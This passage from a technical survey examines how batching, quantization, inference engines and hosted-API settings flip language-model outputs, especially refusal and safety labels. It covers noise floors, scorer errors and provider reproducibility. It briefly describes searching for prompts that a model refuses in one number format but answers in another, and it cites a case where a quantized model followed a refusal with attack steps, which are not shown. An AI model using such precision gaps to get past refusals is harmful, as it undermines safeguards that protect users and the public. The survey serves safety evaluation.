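Rane set a pass-or-fail rule for new configurations: a configuration fails if its excess is clearly above 0.5 points and passes if it is clearly below. To check the rule, Rane treated each of the three restarts in turn as a new configuration and used the other two as the reference. All three should have passed, since nothing had changed.

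The numbers of differing items in the table follow from Rane's published rates.

| Restart treated as new | Average number of items on which it differed from the other two | Items on which the other two differed (the floor) | Excess (points) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 43.5 | 53 | −0.28 | Pass |
| Second | 57.5 | 25 | +0.96 | Fail |
| Third | 39 | 62 | −0.68 | Pass |

The second restart failed because the other two happened to differ on only 25 items, while the other pairs differed on 53 and 62. With two reference runs, the floor comes from a single pair, so it depends on how closely those two runs happen to agree.

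Rane calculated the confidence intervals by resampling the items, so they reflected how the result might vary with different questions but not with another restart. With thousands of items, the interval can be narrow even when the floor is estimated from a single pair of runs. Rane recommends at least three reference runs, including some with the requests reordered, but these results show that even three leave the floor uncertain.

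In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) started the same 4-bit version of a 27-billion-parameter model three times and compared its answers on 2,400 questions. The second and third runs differed on 4 answers, but each differed from the first on 22. An evaluator who had only the second and third runs would have underestimated the variation between identical runs more than fivefold.

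The researchers could not identify the cause with certainty. The first run had compiled its program from scratch and used a longer list of questions, while the later two had loaded a saved copy of the program. Restarts that share such conditions may agree more closely than restarts in ordinary operation, so an evaluator may need to vary the conditions deliberately.

### Floors in other models and engines

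Blagojevich and Sunderland studied two decision models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, which pick one option from a fixed list instead of writing text. They counted how many of the 2,400 decisions differed after they restarted the server, changed other parts of the configuration or stored the weights in fewer bits.

| What changed | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart, llama.cpp, BF16 | 0 | 0 |
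| Restart, vLLM, BF16 | 0 | 4 |
| Restart, vLLM, FP8 | 5 | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM, 4-bit | 20 | 22 |
| Different engine, BF16 | 6–8 | 13–16 |
| Batch size 8 instead of 1 | 8 | 15 |
| Different kernel for one type of layer | 10 | 14 |
| 8-bit weights instead of BF16, same engine | 21–51 | 25–39 |
| 4-bit weights instead of BF16, same engine | 139 | 84–136 |

Identical runs differed on 0 to 0.92% of decisions. llama.cpp handled one request at a time and reproduced its results exactly, while vLLM had 16 requests in progress and usually did not. This fits Thinking Machines' explanation for the variation, although Blagojevich and Sunderland did not confirm the cause.

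In vLLM, the variation between identical runs depended on the model and the number format. In the 9B model it rose as the number of bits fell, but in the 27B model FP8 was the most stable of the three formats. Each version of a model therefore needs its own repeat runs. Switching the 9B model to one form of 8-bit weights changed 21 decisions, and restarting the 4-bit version changed 20, so the two effects would be hard to tell apart without repeat runs.

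An operator could easily switch to the different kernel without noticing. The software library selected one of three kernels according to which packages it could load, and the version that Blagojevich and Sunderland used did not report which one was in use. Installing an unrelated package could therefore change as many decisions as restarting the server.

The share of outputs that changed at all was a poor guide to the number of flips, because frequent tiny changes can flip fewer decisions than rare larger ones. Restarting the 27B model in BF16 altered at least one logit on 93% of questions but flipped only 4 decisions. Restarting its 4-bit version altered logits on only 13% of questions but flipped 22.

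*Flide* (2026) compares a server's answers to a single client with its answers while 64 clients are using it. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite its largest change in vLLM as 3.2%. *Instability Floors* (2026), which concerns fairness audits of clinical AI agents, ran four local models at temperature zero. The instability floor fell to zero for three of them and to 0.027 for the fourth.

### Batching and refusals

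Kadadekar measured the effect of batching on refusals in the four studies behind *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*. In the first, three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters answered prompts alone and in batches of up to 32, with greedy decoding in FP16. Labels flipped on 0.51% of the safety prompts and 0.14% of the capability questions. Batching seemed to affect safety more than capability.

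Much of that difference may come from how the study made the comparison. Chimeraforge reports that the models took about three to five times as long to respond to the safety prompts. A model uses roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so longer responses are a more likely reason than the one Chimeraforge suggests, which is that decisions about refusal need more computation. Longer responses also offer more chances for a token to change, as Rane's results show.

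The flip rate also varied with the type of prompt. Chimeraforge describes a smaller rerun on 187 prompts, chosen partly because they had flipped before or had borderline scores. In that rerun, 27 of 1,605 safety comparisons flipped (1.68%), against 5 of 1,200 capability comparisons (0.42%). About 12 of the safety flips were on TruthfulQA, 10 on the social bias questions of BBQ, 5 on jailbreak prompts and none on AdvBench.

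Kadadekar's appendix lists TruthfulQA as a capability test, while Chimeraforge counts it as a safety test. Counting it as a capability test changes the rates to 1.2% for safety and 1.1% for capability, which removes nearly all of the difference. The rerun therefore provides little evidence about refusals in particular, and most of its safety flips did not involve harmful requests.

Kadadekar's second study extended the test to 15 models and found no general tendency for safety labels to flip more often than capability labels. The rates were 0.75% for safety and 0.80% for capability, a ratio of 0.94. The ratio depended on the choice of models. According to the detailed report on the study, Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 141* (2026), it was 1.36 in the first group of seven models and 0.78 in the next group of eight.

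Individual models differed much more, from no safety flips for TinyLlama to 2.39% for Phi-2. The type of safety training did not explain the differences. The share of texts that changed predicted them much better, with a correlation of 0.91. Part of the correlation is automatic, because a pattern-matching scorer can flip a label only if the text changes. Operators can still use the share of changed texts as an easy first check, since comparing texts requires no scoring.

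Fu and colleagues found that numerical variation in token probabilities was about the same size in different models. They suggest that differences in results are therefore more likely to come from how often the most likely tokens have nearly equal probabilities and how long the responses are. If so, Phi-2 would have had more borderline prompts or longer responses rather than less accurate arithmetic.

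### How scorer errors inflate a rare flip rate

Kadadekar manually reviewed 63 apparent flips from the three-model study and judged 17 of them (27%) to be genuine, which lowers the estimated flip rate. Banterhearts Research Lab's *Conclusive Report 138-143* (2026) multiplies an automated flip rate of about 0.6% by this share to get a corrected rate of 0.16%. Applying the same share to the published safety rate of 0.51% gives 0.14%, equal to the rate for capability questions. The original difference between safety and capability may therefore be largely an effect of scoring, though nobody reviewed the capability flips in the same way.

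A small scoring error can overwhelm a rare event. Let f be the true flip rate, and let e be the chance that the scorer reports a flip when the model's behaviour has not changed. If the scorer misses no genuine flips, the measured rate is

f + (1 − f)e

With a true flip rate f of 0.16% and a false-flip rate e of 0.44% on unchanged cases, the measured rate is 0.6%, almost four times the true rate. The scorer correctly reports no flip in 99.56% of the unchanged cases, but nearly three quarters of the flips it does report are false. The same error rate matters much less when real flips are common. If 20% of labels really flipped, the scorer would measure 20.35%, and fewer than 2% of the reported flips would be false.

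All of these errors must come from changed texts. Since 6% to 10% of texts changed in this study, the scorer wrongly reported a flip for roughly 5% to 8% of the changed texts.

Scoring errors can also bias results in one direction. The original scorer recognized "can't" with a straight apostrophe but not with a curly one, so it counted some refusals as compliance. Fixing this removed five apparent flips from safe to unsafe, all from one AdvBench prompt. Unsafe flips fell from 31 to 26, while safe flips stayed at 18. The p-value for a tendency towards unsafe flips rose from 0.09 to 0.29.

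The corrected rate is approximate. With 17 genuine flips among 63, sampling error alone would allow a rate between about 0.11% and 0.23%, and the result also depends on one reviewer's judgement. The 15-model study had no manual review, so its rates may be too high by an unknown factor. Replacing the patterns with a language model would not necessarily help. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports flip rates of 2.8% and 7.9% for two judge models at temperature zero, many times the rate Kadadekar was trying to measure.

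If the true rate is near 0.16%, a test of 100 prompts would find no genuine flips about 85% of the time, so finding none is almost no evidence that batching has no effect.

### Flips towards and away from refusal

Kadadekar's third study tested whether the content of the other requests in a batch affects a reply. It found no overall effect on safety, but it could reliably detect only changes of at least 4.7 percentage points. It also confirmed that the requests had shared a batch in only 22% of cases. The few flips were mostly in the unsafe direction, unlike those in the 15-model study.

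| Study | Flips to a less safe label | Flips to a safer label |
|---|---|---|
| Three models, after the apostrophe fix | 26 | 18 |
| 15 models | 81 | 159 |
| Different batch contents | 28 | 3 |

Counting the same prompt more than once can produce such contradictory results. The first two studies compared one unbatched run with runs at five batch sizes. If a borderline prompt happens to get a refusal in the unbatched run and an answer in the other five, it counts as five unsafe flips. The totals may therefore depend on how the model happened to respond to a few borderline prompts in the unbatched run.

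The finding that 28 of 31 flips were unsafe may have a similar weakness, because the flips come from three conditions with about ten each, and the same prompts may have flipped in all three. In that case the evidence would be closer to nine unsafe flips out of ten, which has a two-sided p-value of about 0.02. That is still suggestive, but much weaker than the reported interval of 75% to 97% for the unsafe share implies, since the interval treats all 31 flips as independent.

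### Separating reordered arithmetic from the configuration

For the fourth study, Kadadekar selected 55 cases whose scores had changed in the three-model study and reran them on an H100, a data-centre GPU. With vLLM's ordinary kernels, 25 texts changed and 22 labels flipped. With batch-invariant kernels, no texts or labels changed.

All 22 flips were on safety prompts. Fifteen went in the same direction as before, and seven went the opposite way on the new hardware, which is further evidence that the direction of a flip is not a fixed property of the prompt. Reordered arithmetic caused these flips, since nothing else differed between the two sets of runs. Kadadekar chose the 55 cases because they had changed before, so the rate of 22 in 55 does not measure how common flips are in general.

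Rane showed that batch-invariant kernels remove the flips caused by reordered arithmetic and leave those caused by the configuration itself. The exact features, including speculative decoding, caused flips only through reordered arithmetic, while FP8 caused flips that remained with batch-invariant kernels. Kadadekar showed that the flips from reordered arithmetic include changes in safety labels. That study did not vary the number format, so it cannot show whether changing the format would still flip refusals with batch-invariant kernels.

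Neither experiment tested speculative decoding on harmful prompts with batch-invariant kernels. But a harmful prompt goes through the same arithmetic as a maths problem, and a refusal cannot change if the output text stays the same. Rane's zero changes on 3,380 items are therefore good evidence that speculative decoding would not change refusals on the same model and software. They are weaker evidence about other setups because, as Rane notes, a feature might fall back on an ordinary kernel in another version of vLLM or on another GPU, and would then no longer be exact.

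A test with batch-invariant kernels also misses variation that users will see if the operator serves the model with ordinary kernels, because results on borderline prompts will still flip as traffic changes, with or without speculative decoding. Estimating how often this happens requires repeated runs with the ordinary kernels, at realistic traffic levels and with the requests in varying order.

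## Comparisons across wider changes of precision

Even with batch-invariant kernels, an FP8 cache flipped 3.9% of the grades in Rane's experiment, and lower-precision formats may flip refusals too. Kadadekar's switch between BF16 and FP16 changed many texts but had little effect on safety rates. Formats with fewer bits could have a larger effect. The studies so far suggest that average refusal rates usually stay about the same at 8 bits, but that some 4-bit versions of a model refuse noticeably more or less than the original.

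### FP8, 8-bit and 4-bit formats

Operators quantize a model mainly to save memory. In a common method, the software divides each weight matrix into small groups, finds the smallest and largest weight in each group, and spaces the allowed values evenly between them. Eight bits give 256 allowed values and 4 bits give 16. FP8 also uses 8 bits but keeps an exponent and a fraction, so its values are closer together near zero than among large weights.

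The table shows how each format would store a weight of 0.034, in a group whose weights run from −0.08 to 0.07.

| Format | Spacing near 0.034 | Stored value |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 0.00003 | 0.033997 |
| BF16 | 0.00024 | 0.033936 |
| 8-bit integer | 0.00059 | 0.034118 |
| FP8 (E4M3 variant) | 0.0039 | 0.035156 |
| 4-bit integer | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Here, the 8-bit integer format is about 2.4 times as coarse as BF16, FP8 is 16 times as coarse, and the 4-bit format is 41 times as coarse. A result for "8-bit" weights may therefore not hold for FP8.

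Quantization also differs from a switch between BF16 and FP16 because it changes the weights themselves. A model published in BF16 has practically the same weights in FP16, because FP16 has more fraction bits and nearly all weights fall within its range. Only the intermediate values round differently, and those depend on the prompt. The weight errors from quantization are the same for every prompt, so they can shift the responses to many prompts in the same direction.

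A simple model shows why this matters. Let s be the logit of a refusing token minus that of a complying token at the step that decides the response, so that the model refuses when s is above zero. A change of format adds some amount δ to s, which varies between prompts. If a share f of the prompts lies in each unit of s near zero, then approximately

flip rate = f × average size of δ

net change in refusals = f × average of δ

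Suppose f is 5% and δ is +0.4 on half of the prompts and −0.4 on the rest. Then 2% of labels flip and the refusal rate stays the same. If δ is +0.4 on every prompt, 2% of labels still flip, but all towards refusal, so the refusal rate rises by 2 percentage points.

### First tokens, one change at a time

In *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, Wu and Xu (2026) measured how much several changes disturb the logits of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They recorded the logits of the first output token on 500 TruthfulQA questions. Most comparisons changed a single factor.

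| What changed | Largest change in any logit (average over prompts) | Prompts with a new top token |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 to FP16 | 0.03 | 0.6% |
| FP32 to BF16 | 0.26 | 1.8% |
| Engine, from Hugging Face to vLLM, in BF16 | 0.28 | 1.0% |
| Batch size, from 1 to 50, in BF16 | 0.28 | 1.0% |
| FP32 to FP8 weights | 0.97 | 4.4% |
| BF16 to FP8 weights | 0.99 | 3.6% |
| Attention routine, in BF16 | 2.08 | 8.0% |

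Wu and Xu simulated the "FP8 weights" by rounding the weights to FP8 and doing the arithmetic in BF16. A server that also computes in FP8 would add more error.

The last row compares two ways of computing attention. The textbook method rounds its intermediate results to BF16, while the fused method used by modern engines keeps them in FP32. Switching between them changed more first tokens than switching to FP8 weights did, even though both attention methods would be labeled "BF16". In FP32, switching between them changed no first tokens.

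Tokens changed only on prompts with a small top-two gap, as the flip condition predicts. For the FP16 kernels, and for BF16 with fused attention, they changed only among the 39 prompts with a gap below 0.25. A gap of 0.25 corresponds to probabilities of about 56% and 44% if the top two tokens hold all the probability. With FP8 weights, tokens also changed on prompts with gaps of up to 1, or about 73% and 27%. No tokens changed on the 376 prompts with a larger gap.

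If the first token usually determines whether a model refuses, FP8 weights could change that outcome for more borderline prompts than BF16 weights could. But Wu and Xu did not measure refusals, and a different first token on a TruthfulQA question may change only the wording of the answer.

### DriftBench and its 8% flip rate

*DriftBench* (Vitale, 2026) reports far more safety flips than the studies that changed one factor at a time. The benchmark contains 236,985 responses from 105 configurations, or 2,257 per configuration. The configurations combine five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, four types of GPU, three engines (vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM) and three formats (FP16, FP8 and FP4). All responses used greedy decoding. On average, changing the configuration flipped 7.97% of safety labels, 16.74% of mathematics grades, 1.55% of grades on long-context tasks and 0.09% of code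 grades.

A safety flip is a change from "safe" to "unsafe" or the reverse. In the most prominent case, Vitale moved Llama 3.1 8B from an H100 GPU in FP16 to a B200 GPU in FP8, using SGLang both times. Of 520 prompts, 124 flipped (23.85%). Sixty-five went from safe to unsafe and 59 went the other way, a net change of 1.15 percentage points.

Chance would often produce a split of 65 to 59 (McNemar p ≈ 0.65), but this doesn't establish that the safety rate stayed the same. The 90% interval for the net change runs from −2.4 to 4.7 points, so a test of equivalence within 3 points would fail. The GPU and the number format also changed together, and separating their effects would require an FP16 run on the B200 or an FP8 run on the H100. On the H100 alone, changing from FP16 to FP8 gave about 3% flips, but that figure isn't broken down by task.

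The benchmark's average is about 16 times the 0.51% that Kadadekar measured for batching, and 50 times the rate after manual review. Several features of the benchmark may explain the gap, including how much changes between configurations. Vitale trained a model to predict the flip rate from the configuration, and the feature for TensorRT-LLM accounted for 25% of the model's predictive importance. No number format was among the top five features, so the choice of engine may matter more than the format. Engines can differ in more than arithmetic, for instance in how they apply the chat template.

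The published flip rates also appear to include ordinary variation between identical runs. Neither Vitale's presentation nor the abstract mentions a noise floor. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* found that greedy reruns of an unchanged configuration changed 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts. Variation of that size could account for a substantial part of the 7.97%, though not for the 23.85%. It would also make Vitale's recommended 1% limit on safety flips hard to apply, because some servers would exceed the limit after a restart.

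Scoring errors could inflate the rate further, as they did in Kadadekar's batching study. The 0.09% rate on code, however, may be too low. In Du and colleagues' experiments, switching between BF16 and FP16 alone flipped 2.4% of test results on code. The lower rate across much larger changes of precision suggests that the benchmark's code grades detect fewer changes in behaviour.

Some of the flips are clearly real. On one AdvBench prompt, the H100 response refused and offered to discuss cybersecurity defence. The B200 response also opened with a refusal, but then gave five steps for the attack. This is an exception to the pattern in which the opening determines the label, so a scorer that read only the first sentence would have missed the flip.

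Vitale also found flips at a temperature of 0.7, with a "residual" rate of 2.7% for safety. This is lower than the rate under greedy decoding, which is surprising because sampling itself adds flips. Vitale probably averaged several samples per prompt or subtracted the variation between them, but the presentation gives no formula.

### Refusals in 8-bit and 4-bit models

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared quantized versions of three small models with their BF16 originals. Greedy reruns of 100 prompts gave identical text for the two models tested this way, so the noise floor was practically zero. In the "forced start" test, the software supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests, and the model continued the reply. In the "free start" test, the models wrote their entire replies to 400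 jailbreak prompts themselves.

The table gives flip rates in per cent and net changes in points. A positive net change means more compliance.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, forced start: labels flipped | 9.6 | 10.1 | 3.0 |
| 8-bit, forced start: net change | +0.7 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| 4-bit, forced start: labels flipped | 18.0 | 18.5 | 8.0 |
| 4-bit, forced start: net change | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
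| 4-bit, free start: net change | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

The 8-bit results repeat the pattern from the BF16 and FP16 comparison. Most texts and up to a tenth of the labels changed, but label changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled. At 4 bits they did not always cancel. Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content more often, while Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreaks, with 54 prompts changing from compliance to refusal and 13 changing the other way. Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak also rose by 5.7 points, so it had not become better at recognizing harm.

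The size of Qwen2.5-3B's shift is uncertain. It was 19.4 points by Kaya's hand labels, with an interval from 6 to 33, but 6.2 points by the judge model's. Most of the disagreement was over replies that the 128-token limit cut off soon after they began to comply.

Kaya then tested whether any error of the same size would have the same effect. The table shows the net change in compliance when Kaya scaled or reversed the real 4-bit rounding error, or replaced it with random errors of the same size.

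| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real error, reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Real error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Average of six random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |

The net change grew roughly in proportion to the error and appeared to reverse when the error was reversed, though neither reversed result was significant alone. The simple model predicts this pattern if a particular rounding error pushes many prompts the same way. A single random error could also push many prompts the same way. The six random errors for Llama produced net changes from −7.3 to +6.5 points, and only their average was close to zero. The direction therefore depends on the particular error, and two 4-bit versions of one model can shift in opposite directions.

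The simple model fits the flip rates less well. The 4-bit format is about 17 times as coarse as the 8-bit one but flipped only about twice as many labels. Under a forced start, many responses waver between refusing and complying, and once any early token changes, the rest of the response is close to a new random sample, so larger errors add few further flips. Sampled runs support this explanation. At temperature 0.7, two runs of the same BF16 model disagreed on 15.1% of labels for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B, similar to the greedy 4-bit comparisons.

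Kaya's three sampled runs of each version also illustrate the weakness of excess flip rates. For Qwen2.5-3B, a BF16 run and a 4-bit run disagreed on 18.1% of labels, 3.0 points more than two BF16 runs did, and the interval for that excess includes zero. An evaluator who looked only at the excess could have missed the shift towards harmful content.

### Larger losses, and what quality scores missed

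Some 4-bit models lose far more of their refusals. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested six models with up to 7 billion parameters, each in up to nine quantized or full-precision versions, for a total of 51 versions. The baseline was FP16 where available and otherwise the highest precision retained. Kadadekar used fixed decoding settings and does not state the number of seeds.

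In ten versions, refusals fell by 11 to 68 points while the main quality score, which compares the meaning of the output with a reference text, fell by at most about 2 points. Seven of the ten used AWQ or GPTQ, two methods that use sample text to choose how to round weights to 4 bits. The largest drop in refusals, 68 points, was in Llama-3.2-1B with GPTQ, whose quality score rose by 8.5 points, so a team that checked only quality would have missed the drop.

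The published changes in refusals all match whole numbers out of 220, the combined size of the AdvBench and jailbreak sets. With that many prompts, chance cannot plausibly explain the larger losses. The smaller losses depend more on the scorer. The refusal figures appear to come from pattern matching, which can miss refusals worded in unexpected ways, and the affected models varied their wording more. One model in the 3-bit format Q3_K_S lost 13.6 points by this measure, but the judge model's scores changed by at most 8.2 points for any model in that format. For AWQ and GPTQ, some of the judge's scores also changed by more than 50 points.

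Kadadekar and Kaya both tested Llama-3.2-3B. In Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ versions, refusals fell by 22.7 and 20.9 points. In Kaya's, AWQ had no significant effect, and GPTQ reduced compliance with jailbreaks by 5.2 points. They used different software and prompts, so their results need not conflict, but knowing the quantization method is not enough to predict its effect on refusals. Their results were similar for Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format of the llama.cpp engine. It changed refusals by less than 3 points in all six of Kadadekar's models, by the judge's labels, and caused no significant shift in either model that Kaya tested.

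Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found fewer losses. They tested nine models at 16, 8 and 4 bits and at six temperatures, collecting about 322,000 responses, or roughly 2,000 per combination. In seven models, 4-bit weights left the attack success rate unchanged or lowered it, but in SmolLM3-3B the rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) also reports mixed results, with two of five models refusing harmful medical requests substantially less often at 4 bits. The differences between the five models were larger than the change within any one model across precisions.

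Quantizing only the KV cache can also flip individual refusals while barely changing the overall refusal rate. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports results for 520 AdvBench prompts. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B's refusal rate fell from 63.1% to 61.9%, but 50 of its 328 original refusals (15.2%) turned into compliance. Since total refusals fell by only 6, about 44 other prompts must have turned from compliance into refusal, so about 18% of all prompts flipped. Gemma-2-9B, which refused 99% of the prompts at full precision, lost only one refusal. This fits the earlier argument that borderline prompts produce most of the flips.

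In an abstract of the same study, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou report that Mistral-7B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%. Likelihood was no better as a warning in Kaya's experiment, where half of the real rounding error barely changed the probability that Llama-3.2-3B gave to ordinary replies but already cut compliance with jailbreaks by 5.8 points. Accuracy can conceal even more flips. Blagojevich and Sunderland found that a 4-bit version of their 27-billion-parameter decision model had a net loss of 6 correct answers on 31,275 questions, although 436 answers became worse.

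Average refusal rates changed much less at 8 bits. No 8-bit version in Kaya's study shifted significantly after correction for multiple tests, changes in Kadadekar's study were at most 2.6 points when scored by the judge model, and an 8-bit cache moved the AdvBench refusal rates by at most 0.6 points. Kaya and Kadadekar used integer formats, so their results don't show how FP8 weights affect refusals. In Wu and Xu's measurements, FP8 weights disturbed the logits nearly four times as much as BF16 did.

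### Prompts chosen to expose a difference

Even the switch from BF16 to FP16 is safe only on average. Wang and colleagues showed that it is possible to search for inputs that a model refuses in one format and answers in the other.

This is consistent with the small differences Kadadekar measured between the two formats. A test on ordinary prompts estimates how often labels flip among similar prompts. If no labels flip across 3,000 randomly chosen prompts, the true flip rate is probably below 0.1%, so 10,000 similar requests should produce fewer than 10 flips. This estimate applies only when requests are drawn at random from the same pool. A flip rate of 0.1% gives no protection against someone who searches for a prompt whose label flips and then sends it every time.

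## Observations of hosted models

Most of the experiments so far used open-weight models on machines the researchers controlled, so they could choose the number format and the seed. Many widely used models are available only through a provider's API, and the provider chooses the format, the hardware and the batch. The evaluator controls the prompt and a few settings, some of which newer models no longer accept.

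### Seeds

OpenAI has accepted a seed since November 2023, when it offered "mostly deterministic" output to callers who kept the seed and every other parameter the same. Its undated guide *Advanced usage* still makes that offer. Each response also carries a system fingerprint, a code for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and configuration. The code changes when OpenAI updates its servers' numerical configuration, so an evaluator can tell that the arithmetic may have changed. The code does not identify the number format, and it also changes when the caller alters a request parameter.

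A matching seed and fingerprint do not guarantee identical text. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, says in an undated guide that some variation is "not uncommon" even when both match.

OpenAI may be phasing out the seed parameter. According to *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, an undated post on its developer forum, the parameter is deprecated in the older Chat Completions interface and missing from the newer one, Responses. In late 2026, OpenAI was recommending Responses for new projects.

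Google's Gemini interface also takes a seed. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, which is undated, describes responses at temperature zero as "mostly deterministic". Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for October 2026 name three sampling parameters, temperature, top_p and top_k, but no seed. (The last two limit which tokens the software may draw.)

Setting a seed also does not ensure that the provider keeps serving the same model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) distinguishes deterministic controls, which reduce variation within one fixed version of a model, from reproducible replay, which would require the provider to keep serving that version.

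### Temperature

Evaluators can no longer request greedy decoding from Anthropic's newest models. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, with entries up to 23 November 2026, the API version of 21 October 2026 returns an error for any request that sets temperature, top_p or top_k. Under earlier API versions, Claude 4.7 and later models reject any value except the default. In early December 2026, only four models on Anthropic's own API could still run at temperature zero: Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, which retires in January 2027. Even at temperature 0.0, "the results will not be fully deterministic", according to Anthropic's documentation as quoted in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026).

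Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, also reasons before it answers, and callers cannot turn this off, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. As with other reasoning models, this weakens the argument that the first few tokens settle whether the model refuses.

OpenAI's late-2026 reference page warns that support for parameters can differ by model, "particularly for newer reasoning models". In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, an undated forum thread, a user who requested a temperature of 0.1 from GPT-5 nano got an error saying that only the default of 1 was supported. Another undated forum post reports that GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature under its default reasoning setting, while GPT-5.5 does not.

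OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, ignores the temperature setting for Claude Sonnet 5 instead of returning an error, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* (undated). An evaluator who requests temperature zero there will receive sampled text without warning and may report it as greedy output.

On some models, changing the temperature may also switch off a watermark. *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (Campus Technology, August 2026) describes how Anthropic's software slightly influences the choice between plausible tokens, leaving a statistical pattern that a detector can find. Anthropic says this has no practical effect on content. It extended the watermark to Sonnet 4.6 on 3 November 2026, but text generated at a non-default temperature might not carry it. A comparison of Sonnet 4.6 at its default temperature and at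 zero may therefore also compare watermarked with unwatermarked text. The effect on refusals is probably tiny, but nobody outside Anthropic can hold the watermark constant while changing the temperature.

### Number format and model version

Of the seven hosting services that Abraham and Bucknall examined for their August 2026 paper, only Together AI published the number format of each model. Together AI served OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, while Groq served the same weights in a format it did not disclose. Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds did not disclose their formats either. Some 4-bit versions of a model refuse noticeably more or less often than the original, so this omission matters more than a choice between BF16 and FP16 would.

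A hosted model can change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek's identifier "deepseek-chat" pointed to ten documented releases over nineteen months. Some changes come without notice. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) reports that on 19 September 2026 requests for "deepseek-v4-flash" began to reach a newer model. The researchers noticed because the model name returned with each response had changed, and they excluded the later results from their analysis.

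Replicate, another host, identifies each deployment by a content hash, a code computed from the deployment's files. An evaluator who records the hash can later confirm that the files are identical. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at any other provider or host. However, the hash would not show how requests were batched, so identical files could still produce different text.

### Repeatability at temperature zero

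Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*) ran an early test in which they asked five hosted models each multiple-choice question ten times, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. For each task, they measured the share of questions on which all ten responses were identical and the share on which all ten final answers agreed. The table gives results for two OpenAI models when the prompt included a few worked examples.

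| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo: same text | GPT-3.5 Turbo: same answer | GPT-4o: same text | GPT-4o: same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 46.0% | 96.4% | 46.0% | 99.6% |
| Humorous film and band names | 5.6% | 66.0% | 0% | 95.2% |
| Professional accounting | 76.6% | 91.1% | 4.6% | 66.7% |
| College mathematics | 76.0% | 89.0% | 0% | 50.0% |

Answers often stayed the same when the wording changed, as they did in the experiments on local models. Across all the tasks, longer outputs tended to be less stable.

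As with Larsen's five seeds, ten runs reveal more disagreement than two would. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave mixed answers to 3.6% of the directions questions, but two runs would differ on only about 0.7% to 2% of them, depending on how the ten split. Atil and colleagues' abstract reports a gap of up to 70% between best and worst possible performance, which they calculated by combining the best result for each question into one score and the worst into another. No single run scored that high or that low, and accuracy in actual runs varied by up to 15 points.

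They could not inspect the hosted systems, but when they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimizations, its output repeated exactly. This suggests that the variation in hosted models' output comes from how providers serve the models, including batching, rather than from the models themselves.

More recent models still give varying outputs at temperature zero. In *The Great Pretender* (May 2026), researchers sent each prompt ten times at that setting. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, although both came from the same provider.

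*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, August 2026), the latest large measurement, tested 38 models on graduate economics problems, running each problem five times with a requested temperature of zero. Its consistency score starts at 1 and drops by 0.2 for each change of answer. The score averaged 0.86 to 0.88 across the four versions of the test, which is 0.6 to 0.7 changes per question. If the score counts changes from one run to the next, about one repeat in six produced a different answer.

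That rate is far above the flip rates measured on local models under greedy decoding, but several things probably raised it. The problems were hard enough that the models got nearly half of them wrong, and many of the models reason at length by default. All requests also went through OpenRouter, so the temperature setting may have had no effect on some models, and repeats of the same question may have gone to different hosts.

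None of these studies measured refusals. *The name is not the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, measured them, though at temperature 1.0. Its author sent the same 100 harmful requests to one Gemini model name through two routes and found a large difference in the responses. Between runs, 36 of the 100 decisions flipped, nearly three times the highest rate estimated from Larsen's open-weight models at that temperature. At a flip rate of 36%, sampling alone gives the difference between two single runs of 100 prompts a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. The overall gap between routes can therefore be real even though the result for any one prompt is unreliable, and the author interprets the results the same way.

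### An audit of thirteen providers

Two routes to the same model name can differ in system prompt and safety filters as well as arithmetic, so the evaluator needs to know what each route serves. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, an audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, checked whether public documentation provides this information for seven model developers and six hosting providers.

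The audit's chain-of-custody criterion requires documentation that links a published safety evaluation to the system in use. A provider must identify the exact version it evaluated and show, through the API, which version is running. It must also explain which changes in behaviour would trigger a new evaluation or narrow the earlier safety claims. None of the 13 providers met the full criterion.

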